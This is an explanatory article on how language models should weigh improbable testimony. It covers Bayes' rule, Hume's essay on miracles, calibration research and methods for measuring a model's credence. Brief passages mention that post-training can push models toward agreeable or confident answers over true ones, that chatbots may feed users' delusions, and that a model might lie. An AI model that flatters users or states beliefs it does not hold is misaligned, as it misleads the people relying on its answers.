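# How language models weigh extraordinary and unfalsifiable claims

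## Credence, testimony and improbable claims

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict which words come next. Most people encounter them as chatbots, which receive claims such as a user's description of a strange illness, a web page's report that a government has fallen, or an email's promise of a fortune. Some of these claims are very improbable, and some can never be checked. Like people, language models can err by accepting such claims too easily or by dismissing surprising ones that are true. A chatbot may feed a user's delusion by accepting it, or leave a user without help by dismissing a real emergency.

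Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and express it as a probability, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* opens with an example in which the author strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will stay alive until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. The term can be applied to language models without assuming that they have an inner life. A model's credence in a statement is the probability it assigns to that statement. Researchers measure it either by asking the model for a figure or by reading the probabilities it computes for possible answers.

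Credences are well calibrated when they match how often the statements turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 90% to many statements, about nine in ten of them are true. Calibration describes many judgements together, so a single miss at 90% is weak evidence of poor calibration.

Developers build a chatbot in two stages, and either can affect its credences. They first train a base model only to predict text. A base model given the first lines of a news story will continue it, true or false, because its training favoured likely continuations. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Typically, people or other programs rate its answers, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that score well. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable or confident answer to a true one, so post-training can move a model's credences, or what it states about them, away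 from what the base model learned from the text.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a credence move when new evidence comes in? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that goes back to a paper by Thomas Bayes, which appeared in 1763. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The explainer *Bayes' rule*, on the website LessWrong, gives the odds form:

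posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With H for the claim, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given that", the rule reads:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

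A companion tutorial, *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, works through a medical example. Out of 100 students, 20 have a disease, so the prior odds that any one of them is sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4 after a positive test, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%. The counts give the same result, since 18 sick students and 24 healthy ones test positive, and 18 out of 42 is about 43%. A test that came back positive for 60% of the sick students and 20% of the healthy ones would change the odds by the same factor, because the update depends only on the ratio.

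Flagging fewer healthy students can raise that ratio much more than catching more sick ones can. If the test caught every sick student instead of 90% of them, the ratio would rise only from 3 to 3.3. If it instead flagged 0.3% of the healthy students rather than 30%, the ratio would rise to 300. Very strong evidence is therefore nearly always evidence that would rarely appear if the claim were false.

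### Testimony for miracles

The most famous treatment of improbable testimony, David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748; 1910 edition), slightly predates Bayes' paper. Hume starts from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". People trust witnesses, he argues, only because experience has taught them that reports usually agree with the facts. When a witness reports something rare, however, the listener's experience that such things seldom happen counts against the report. The listener should then go with the stronger of the two bodies of experience, but less confidently than if they had not conflicted.

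A miracle is the most extreme kind of improbable claim. Hume defines it as a violation of the laws of nature, and those laws rest on uniform experience, so the evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be. He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. When someone tells him that a dead man was restored to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the person is lying or mistaken, and he rejects the greater miracle.

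In the second half of the essay, Hume observes that surprise and wonder are pleasant feelings, and that people enjoy passing on whatever produces them. He compares the spread of miracle stories with gossip in country towns, where two young people of equal rank can hardly meet twice before the neighbours say they will marry. The comparison matters for the later arithmetic because it concerns how often a particular kind of story circulates when the event it describes has not happened.

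Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes' paper published, thought the maxim wrong. He held that an event's improbability is no reason to discount a report of it, so if a witness is wrong one time in ten, whatever he reports has a nine in ten probability of being true. People don't doubt a newspaper's lottery results just because each winning number was unlikely, so Price's argument is better than it may look.

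### Two reports with the same prior

Peter Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, examines a lottery report and a medical test, which together show where the maxim and Price's reply each fail. The contrast is clearest when the two claims have the same prior, say one in ten million.

In a hypothetical lottery with ten million tickets, a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time. One morning it reports that ticket 4,718,306 has won. The prior odds on that ticket were 1 to 9,999,999. If the ticket won, the chance of this report was 99%. If it lost, the newspaper had to make an error, which happens 1% of the time, and print this number out of 9,999,999 wrong ones. The chance of that is about one in a billion. Dividing 0.99 by one billionth gives a likelihood ratio of about 990 million, so the posterior odds are 99 to 1 and the reader should give the report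 a credence of 99%.

Now suppose a witness reports a miracle to which the listener gives the same prior of one in ten million. The witness would certainly report the miracle if it happened, but she has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning she also reports this miracle on one in a hundred occasions when there was none. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 9,999,999 gives 100 to 9,999,999, so the listener should give the miracle a credence of about one in 100,000.

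| | Winning ticket | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of this report if the claim is true | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of this report if the claim is false | about 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 990 million | 100 |
| Credence after the report | 99% | about 1 in 100,000 |

Counting cases gives the same result. Over a billion draws, ticket 4,718,306 wins about a hundred times. The newspaper reports 99 of those wins and names the ticket by mistake about once. Over ten million occasions for a miracle, one miracle happens and the witness reports it, but the witness also reports roughly 100,000 miracles that never happened.

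The newspaper and the witness are each wrong 1% of the time. The newspaper's errors are spread over millions of lottery tickets, so it would very rarely name this particular ticket by mistake, whereas the witness's errors all produce the same false story. Assessing a report therefore requires an estimate of how likely that particular report would be if it were false, because the source's overall reliability is not enough.

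Millican makes the point with smaller numbers. If a newspaper is right 99% of the time about a lottery of 1,000 tickets, a reader should be 99% confident in its report of the winning ticket. On its most natural reading, however, the maxim implies that the reader should reject the report, because the 1% chance of error exceeds the ticket's 0.1% chance of winning. The maxim gives the right answer for a medical test that is 99.9% accurate for a condition affecting one person in a million, since only one in 1,002 positive results is correct. It works there because a yes-or-no test can be wrong in only one way.

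Another example in Millican counts against Price. A daily draw has four possible outcomes, each a hundred times rarer than the one before, and a newspaper reports the result correctly 97% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. A report of the most common outcome is then true 99.99% of the time, compared with 49% for the second, just under 1% for the third and less than 0.01% for the rarest. The newspaper is equally accurate for all four outcomes, so Hume was right that rarity lowers credibility. But his threshold is off by a factor of three, because a mistaken report can name any of three wrong outcomes, and in the 1,000-ticket lottery it is off by a factor of 999.

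Millican's proposed repair is to compare the probability of the event with that of a false report of that same event. For testimony to make an improbable event more likely than not, the probability of such a report if the event did not happen must be lower than the probability of the event itself. The lottery report meets this condition, since a false report has a probability of one in a billion and the event one in ten million. The miracle report falls far short, since the probability of a false report is one in a hundred.

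On her own, the witness would need a false-alarm rate below one in ten million to pass, and no human being has a rate that low. If several people each have a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, so three witnesses raise the credence to about 9% and four raise it to about 91%. This result depends almost entirely on independence. A second witness who only repeats what the first told him adds almost nothing, and Millican notes that an atheist has obvious reason to doubt that witnesses to the miracles of a popular religion arrived at their stories separately.

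Evidence as strong as the newspaper's is more common than it sounds. Mark Xu's *Strong Evidence is Common* gives the example of telling a stranger his name. Perhaps one person in a million is called Mark Xu, yet the stranger would probably bet at 20 to 1 that the name is on his driver's licence. Hearing the name therefore provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 million, enough to move the odds from 1 to a million up to 20 to 1.

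Several readers thought this too hasty and raised objections about false reports. One remarked that a man who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister of Singapore, would arouse suspicion. A joker is far more likely to pick a famous name, so false reports are more common for such names. Another reader, Marcello Herreshoff, pointed out that if one person in a thousand carries a perfect forgery of somebody else's licence, looking at licences cannot raise anyone's credence above 99.9%.

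The conclusion in the lottery case reverses in the same way if a stranger emails the reader to say that her own ticket has won. The claim has the same prior as it would if a newspaper had printed it, but it now deserves almost no belief, because fraudsters send that message to great numbers of people who have won nothing.

### What counts as extraordinary

Bayes' rule gives a precise meaning to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. An extraordinary claim has a very low probability given everything known before anyone made it. Extraordinary evidence has a likelihood ratio large enough to overcome those odds. If the prior is one in ten million, the ratio has to reach about ten million before the claim is as likely as not. By this standard, a sincere, detailed and tearful account of a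 miracle may not be extraordinary evidence, even though a lottery result printed in a newspaper is.

Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that the lack of a definition has done harm, because scientists have used the maxim to discredit whatever departs from majority opinion. His main example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. Its supporters could point to iridium, glass spherules and signs of widespread wildfire in sediments of the right age, but two critics labelled it an extraordinary claim and warned that entertaining such stories would weaken science's credibility. Deming also finds earlier definitions unsatisfactory. Marcello Truzzi, who published a version of the maxim before Sagan, equated the extraordinary with the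 unexpected, but what is unexpected varies from person to person. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the example of drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million. The odds in that case are exact, but scientists seldom have the information needed to calculate such odds for a real hypothesis.

Deming's solution, drawn from Hume, is to count observations. A claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations directly contradict it, and establishing it requires an even larger number in its favor. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one sightings of lead floating in the air to establish that it can. This test usefully separates claims that observations contradict from claims that are merely new. For example, observations of falling stones did not make flying machines an extraordinary claim, because stones have neither engines nor wings.

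Counting observations fails as a rule for belief in two ways, though. It gives every observation the same weight, but in the lottery case a single report overturns odds of ten million to one. Deming also holds that if an experimenter changes one parameter of a cold-fusion apparatus, the thousand earlier failures no longer count against the result. They should still count, in proportion to how similar the set-ups were.

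Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, from a site of explanatory articles on mathematics and reasoning, instead defines extraordinary claims by their content. Two features make a claim extraordinary: complexity or precise detail that nothing yet supports, and conflict with deep generalizations about how the world works. Neither alarming consequences nor a small number of believers makes a claim extraordinary. The article's example is the claim that carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere, as judged by someone who knew physics but had never seen a temperature record. The consequences are enormous, but ordinary evidence would have been enough because the claim only requires carbon dioxide to behave as it always does around infrared light.

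Arbital also distinguishes a claim's low prior probability from a speaker's motive to lie, two reasons for doubt that people tend to confuse. Someone who offers to rent out a New York apartment may be running a scam, but owning an apartment in New York is ordinary. The motive to lie makes a false offer more likely, which weakens the offer as evidence without changing the prior.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about the reason for the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, Hanson reports that Yudkowsky applied it to claims with very low priors, while he applied it wherever people too easily claim more than their evidence supports. In Hanson's model, a forecaster receives a noisy signal about the size of the next disaster and gains from both accuracy and attention. A listener should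 lower the forecast once to correct for the exaggeration that attention rewards, and again because large disasters are rarer than small ones. Hanson suspected that exaggeration is the bigger problem in practice, but admitted that he had not shown it. The odds form of Bayes' rule includes both concerns, and a listener has to get both right, Yudkowsky's in the prior odds and Hanson's in the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

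Bayes' rule requires credences to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, but it does not supply the prior. A person who gives 75% to a claim and 30% to its denial is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that such a person would happily pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is false, and would lose $5 either way. Philosophers disagree about what else a prior must satisfy. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which usually means spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them.

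The disagreement matters in practice for extraordinary claims, because the evidence is often too weak to override differences in starting credence. After hearing the same witness, someone who started at one in ten thousand for a miracle will hold a credence of about 1%, while someone who started at one in ten million will be at about one in 100,000. Millican thinks believers and atheists are often in this position. A Christian can agree that the dead stay dead in the ordinary course of nature and still deny that this record measures how likely God was to make an exception. So there may be no single correct credence for a miracle report, but some are still wrong, such as 99% for someone who started at one in ten million and heard one fallible witness.

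### Three kinds of claim and two kinds of error

Improbability is only one way in which a claim can be hard to judge. Another is how far anyone can test it.

Some improbable claims are easy to check, such as the claim that a particular lottery ticket won. The ticket holder can call the lottery office, and a researcher scoring a model's credence in the claim can look up the result.

Other claims are uncheckable, meaning that they could be tested in principle, but neither the model nor the people scoring it can carry out the test. One example is a user's account of what he saw last night while alone on a country road. Another is news of an event after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contain little or nothing), if neither the model nor its scorers can look anything up. A web search can make such news checkable, so whether a claim is uncheckable depends on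 the circumstances as well as the claim itself.

An unfalsifiable claim is one that no possible observation would count against, such as the claim that an undetectable spirit inhabits a chair and affects nothing. Every observation is equally probable whether or not the spirit exists, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the credence stays at its prior. Supernatural claims can, however, be falsifiable. Millican imagines that in 1600 the stars visibly moved to spell out a verse of the Gospel of John in Greek, and that ships later brought matching accounts to England from every inhabited land, with no chance of collusion. He argues that such testimony could establish a miracle. If the ships had arrived without such accounts, that would have counted heavily against the miracle.

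A model can be credulous about any of these claims, giving it more credence than its prior probability and the evidence warrant, or show excessive disbelief, giving it less. In the worked cases, a model that put the miracle at 50% because the witness is usually right would overestimate its probability by a factor of about 50,000. A model that put the lottery report at 1% because winning tickets are rare would show excessive disbelief. No fixed habit avoids both errors, because trusting a 99% reliable source at 99% gives the miracle too much credence, and doubting everything improbable gives the lottery report too little.

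Deming quotes Sagan as considering scientific aloofness and opposition to novelty "as much a problem as public gullibility". The extreme form of disbelief is a credence of exactly zero. No evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

A model can be wrong without making either error. Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince had lived all his life in a hot climate and had only travellers' word to go on, and Hume judged that he "reasoned justly". A model that doubts a true report because the evidence for it is thin may be reasoning just as well. Its disbelief would be excessive if it kept the same low credence after several independent and reliable sources had confirmed the report.

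## How a credence is read from a model

To judge whether a model gives a miracle too much credence, researchers first need a number for that credence. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its text. After "The cat sat on the", it assigns one probability to "mat", another to "chair", and so on through its whole vocabulary. A credence is the probability given to a claim, so researchers need a rule for inferring it from tokens.

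Researchers read a credence from a model in several ways, which can give different figures for the same model and question. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four signals on the same 1,000 questions in each language: the probability of the chosen answer, how often the model repeats that answer, the percentage confidence it states, and the hedge it puts in words.

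### The probability of a sentence

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence is an unreliable way to read a model's credence in the claim the sentence states. The product measures how likely the model is to write that exact sentence, which may have little to do with whether the sentence is true. Length alone can make the product tiny. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, calculate that a sequence of 50 words, each with a probability of 80%, has an overall probability of 0.000014, or about one in 70,000. A long true sentence can therefore have a far lower probability than a short false one, and two wordings of the same claim can have different probabilities.

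Comparing sentences that differ by only one word removes most of the effect of length, but the topic still affects their probabilities. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences about possible and impossible events. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer, which is odd but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible. "Brake" is still a likely word in a text about cars. In the hardest comparison, where only the impossible word suited the topic, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

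### The probability of "yes"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, get round this by asking about the claim. The input is the question "Is it the case that p?", where p stands for the claim, and the output is the model's probability for each possible reply. They add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and call the total as(p). The total for replies that dissent is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then:

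cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

The division leaves out replies that neither assent nor dissent, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. If a model puts 6% probability on assent, 54% on dissent and 40% on refusals, its credence is 6/60, or 10%. A simpler version counts only "yes" and "no", and how closely it matches the full definition varies by model.

Keeling and Street reject the same formula. They argue that if "yes" counts because it expresses an attitude to the claim, "probably" and "unlikely" should count too. But they see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one figure. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies because they want to treat a model's credence and the appropriateness of its hedges as separate questions.

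The omission can be serious for an improbable claim. Suppose a model is asked whether a ghost is real and puts 98% of its probability on "unlikely" and similar replies, 1.5% on "no" and 0.5% on "yes". The formula uses only the last two figures, so it gives a credence of 25% that the ghost is real.

A model's probability of answering "yes" can also depend on how the question is worded. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, but a model can give "yes" a different probability after each, and Keeling and Street consider it arbitrary to prefer either wording. The definition also allows a model to assent to a claim with 70% probability and to its denial with 60%. Hofweber and colleagues would keep the definition and count this against the model's rationality, which coherence tests examine. They concede that the definition fails for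 any model able to lie, because it covers only the beliefs that replies reveal.

### Stated percentages

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, known as its verbalized confidence. This works on any chatbot, including those whose developers hide token probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) reports that OpenAI removed access to many of these probabilities for one of its models.

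Hu and Levy compared the probabilities that six models computed for words and sentences with the models' answers to questions about those words and sentences, such as which word was most likely to come next. The two did not match, and the mismatch generally grew as the questions moved further from plain word prediction. The experiments tested grammar and word choice, not belief, but a similar gap could separate a model's probability of "yes" from the percentage it states.

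Stated percentages also cluster on a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer exam questions, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions, then to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and its three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases, and its answer was right in only 79% of those. When the researchers changed the range to 60–100, the ratings stayed near the top, which suggests that many of them come from habit.

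On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more efficiently than on a scale from 0 to 100, though the gain for GPT-5.2 was small. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) points to a deeper problem, which is that a model may state high confidence because it has committed itself to an answer.

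### Agreement across repeated answers

A stated percentage also depends partly on chance, because a chatbot picks each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. Researchers can use that randomness to measure credence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 attempts has a credence of about 95% in that answer. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its credence in Fincher is about 40%.

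The frequencies depend on settings that the user chooses. The most important is temperature, T, which controls how varied the text is. The model computes a score x for every token and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token k = e^(x_k / T) / sum over all tokens i of e^(x_i / T)

The odds of "yes" against "no" at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 1 to 32 at temperature 2, and 1 to a million at temperature 0.5. The effect is largest for the most lopsided odds, the kind that matter for extraordinary claims.

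Another setting, called top-p, restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, a model that gives "no" a probability of 96% will answer "no" every time. To avoid both distortions, Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all tokens. They argue that even then, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should reliably reflect a credence.

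### Alternatives that the model invents

Asking about a claim can itself raise the model's confidence in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has no information about someone called Kang Ji-hwan. It may give 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990. At most one can be true, so the two credences should not add up to more than 100%.

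When a model has little information about a subject, it relies on whatever the prompt contains, including the claim in question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility. They note that it can be rational, since the fact that someone has made a claim may be evidence for it. By Bayes' rule, though, it is good evidence only if people seldom make false claims of that kind.

Their method, DINCO, measures the inflation and divides it out. The model invents rival answers to the question and gives its confidence in each one separately. The corrected confidence in the original claim c is:

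corrected confidence = confidence in c / max(1, total confidence in c and its rivals)

If the model gives 60% to each of three birth years, the total is 180%, so each year is scaled down to 33%. DINCO uses a separate language program to compare the answers, and gives less weight to alternatives that repeat one another or do not contradict the original claim. It then averages the corrected figure with a measure of how well the model's repeated answers agree.

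To test the idea behind it, the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 trivia questions. If confidence reflected gaps in the model's knowledge, its total confidence across the possible answers to a question would be lower for questions it got wrong. Qwen3-8B gave many wrong answers a confidence near zero, but its total was higher on average for the questions it got wrong, because on some of them it gave high confidence to several incompatible answers.

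On difficult factual questions, the correction reduced the average gap between GPT-4.1's confidence and its accuracy to 0.09, from 0.55 when the model simply judged its own answer. On the trivia questions, DINCO with five rivals and five repeated answers was better calibrated than agreement across 100 repeated answers.

The questions were ordinary trivia and biography, so the method may work poorly for extraordinary claims. It assumes that suggestibility inflates the model's credence in a claim and in its rivals by about the same factor. This is reasonable for two birth years, but less so for a ghost and a draught as explanations of a slammed door. The division also does nothing when the total is below 100%. If a model gives the ghost 5% and the ordinary explanations a combined 90%, the 5% is left unchanged, even if it is too high. The division can only lower a figure, so it cannot correct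 a credence that is too low.

### How far one sentence moves the figure

A single stated probability does not show how a model responds to evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how far that probability moves when the model receives one new sentence. Each item has a photograph's caption and a statement about the scene. For each statement, people had written a strengthener, which is a sentence that makes it more likely, and a weakener, which makes it less likely. In Jhang's illustration of such reasoning, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens the inference.

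The model first gave a probability from the caption alone. In separate conversations, it gave a probability from the caption and one new sentence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang had the model give either a single probability or five estimates with weights, and took the weighted average of the five. The main tests covered 15 configurations (a model and the way it was run), each on 120 or 240 pairs of sentences.

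Jhang's measure of movement averages the rise after a strengthener and the fall after a weakener. With p₀ for the starting probability, and p_S and p_W for the probabilities after each kind of sentence:

movement = ½ [(p_S − p₀) + (p₀ − p_W)] = ½ (p_S − p_W)

The starting probability cancels out, so a movement of 25 points means that the two final probabilities lie 50 points apart. All 15 configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Six of them show the range of results:

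| Model | Movement after "you learned" | Loss of movement after "someone said" | Answers at most 5% or at least 95%: one estimate, then five | Change in movement with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 42%, then 5% | −13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 30%, then 4% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 (may be chance) | 14%, then 4% | −2.3 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 25%, then 14% | −2.5 |
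| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 24%, then 18% | +0.5 (may be chance) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 32%, then 23% | −3.7 |

The individual answers behind these averages are noisy. When Jhang put the same prompt to Qwen3-8B twice, its two answers differed by almost 10 points on average, compared with about 2 points for gpt-6.1-sol. For the two smallest models in the table, between 16% and 29% of the new sentences left the stated probability unchanged. Jhang suspects this is partly because the models give round numbers, so a small change in credence does not show if both answers are 80%.

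Asking for five weighted estimates reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 configurations. That can help, because a model that starts at 100% has no room to move up. But the small models also became much less responsive to evidence, and OLMo-2-7B's estimates moved about two thirds less. Jhang leaves open whether the five estimates improve a model's judgement or merely dampen its response to everything.

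Changing "you learned" to "someone said" is the part of the study closest to Hume's problem of testimony. An anonymous remark should usually count for less than an established fact, and in 13 of the 15 configurations it did, by 2 to 9 points. The difference was modest, however, with the figure for gpt-6.1-sol moving about 25 points on a fact and 20 on hearsay. Hearsay also made movement in the wrong direction more common in all seven configurations where Jhang made this comparison. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may imply that the speaker doubts the remark, or may shift the model's attention from the scene to the conversation.

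Few of the sentences were improbable, but one new sentence, added to a scene at a college football game, claimed that the players were all ten years old. When Gemma 4 26B received this as a fact, its probability for the statement about the scene fell from 80% to 0%. When someone merely said it, the probability rose to 100%. Jhang takes this as a dismissal of hearsay that does not fit college football. Dismissing the remark would justify staying at 80%, but not rising to 100%, because an implausible remark is hardly evidence for the opposite. The rise is therefore either an error or noise between separate conversations.

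The study's results show that models respond to evidence and discount hearsay, but not whether they do either to the right degree. The people who wrote the sentences labelled each one only as a strengthener or a weakener, and no one supplied the probabilities a sensible reader should reach. Even these labels are imperfect, since checkers in the original collection judged about 9% of the weakeners to be strengtheners.

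### Whether models have credences

Some philosophers doubt that any of these methods measures a credence. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real mental state that helps explain its owner's behavior, and they argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean this literally. They find it plausible that models have such states but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model that finds its way through a simulated maze might have degrees of confidence about the layout, or it might rely on statistical patterns in language. They also find it inconclusive that probes can predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, because information about truth may not be a degree of belief.

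Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is defective if it is false, unlike imagining, say, that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. On their view, a base model's internal states are not beliefs, because they function properly whenever they help to predict text, even false text. Post-training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of the states' function. They acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they think is true, which is a looser connection to the truth.

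The two views differ when post-training changes a model's answers. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to answer "no" to every question about ghosts. Under the assent definition, its credence in ghosts is now close to zero. On Keeling and Street's view, the training may have changed only what the chatbot writes, and a researcher would need to show that the state behind its other behaviour had changed too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines the link between confidence and behaviour using questions with four possible answers.

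The dispute also affects what counts as updating. Hofweber and colleagues argued in 2024 that the rules for revising beliefs did not yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Jhang avoids the issue by describing a shift as the difference between the answers to two separate prompts. Calibration tests can also avoid it, because they work whatever the figures represent.

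### Claims that deserve one in a million

Most of these methods are too coarse for extraordinary claims. On a scale of whole percentages, the lowest answer above zero is 1%, which is 10,000 times too high for a claim whose probability should be one in a million. The only lower answer is 0, which the prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* defines as "almost no chance". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses ten verbal classes, and the lowest, "No chance", covers everything from 0 to 10%. The 0–20 scale that suited Dai and Wang's quiz questions is also coarser than whole percentages, with steps of 5%.

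An answer of 0 may therefore come from a model with a sensible credence of one in a million or from one that no evidence could move. Presenting evidence may not reveal which, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises one in a million only to about one in a thousand, which still rounds to 0%. The ratio has to reach about 5,000 before the answer rounds to 1%. Jhang's measure would also barely register the thousandfold increase in the odds, since it amounts to a tenth of a point.

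Rounding a small prior up causes a larger error. A listener who starts at one in ten million and hears the miracle witness's report, which has a likelihood ratio of 100, should end at about one in 100,000. If a model starts at 1% because that is the smallest probability it uses, it ends at about 50%, even when it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

Averaging five weighted estimates can still overstate a very low credence. A single estimate of 5% with a weight of 0.1 keeps the average at 0.5% or more, which is at least 5,000 times one in a million. If the model is instead asked the same question repeatedly, a hundred answers of "no" in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only a probability of "yes" above about 3%. Ruling out anything above one in a million would take about three million such answers. Token probabilities can show such low values directly if the developer discloses them, but they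 are still sensitive to temperature, wording and hedged replies.

Human judgements offer little help as a standard for very unlikely events. In the experiments in *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones but gave both essentially the same likelihood rating, near zero. Putting probabilities into words also loses detail. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests models by converting a number into a phrase and back, and notes that some error is unavoidable if a model uses only a few distinct values.

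Better formats are possible. Jhang allowed decimals, so a model could in principle have answered 0.0001%. A researcher could also ask for odds ("one in how many?"). Models might still choose round numbers, but round odds would at least distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

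## Calibration before and after fine-tuning, and why it says little about rare events

Researchers have mostly tested language models' calibration on exam and trivia questions, and base models have done well. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models from the AI company Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They showed each model questions with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave each letter. For the largest models, options were right about as often as those probabilities implied, and calibration generally improved with size.

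The result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They also showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false, which is closer to judging a claim. The largest model was again well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Extraordinary claims belong near 0%, but none of the proposed answers was extraordinary in the sense of having a low prior probability. Half of them were correct, so the prior for each was 50%.

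Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that relies on human raters. This training seemed to have made the models' probabilities badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three sets of questions. However, temperature changes the most extreme odds most, so the same correction would raise a correct credence of one in a million to about one in 250.

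OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 similarly compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the comparison as evidence that base models are often calibrated and that reinforcement learning can undo that calibration.

### Why base models are calibrated

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to open-ended questions, in more than 650 evaluations covering trivia and mathematics. It measured a model's confidence as the share of its 50 answers to a question that had the same meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

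Their explanation starts with training, which penalises a base model according to how little probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on that group would reduce the penalty, so training should already have corrected the error. This works only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, which answer it is likely to give. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems could not do this, and they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right on school-level problems, but it was often only slightly more common than the next.

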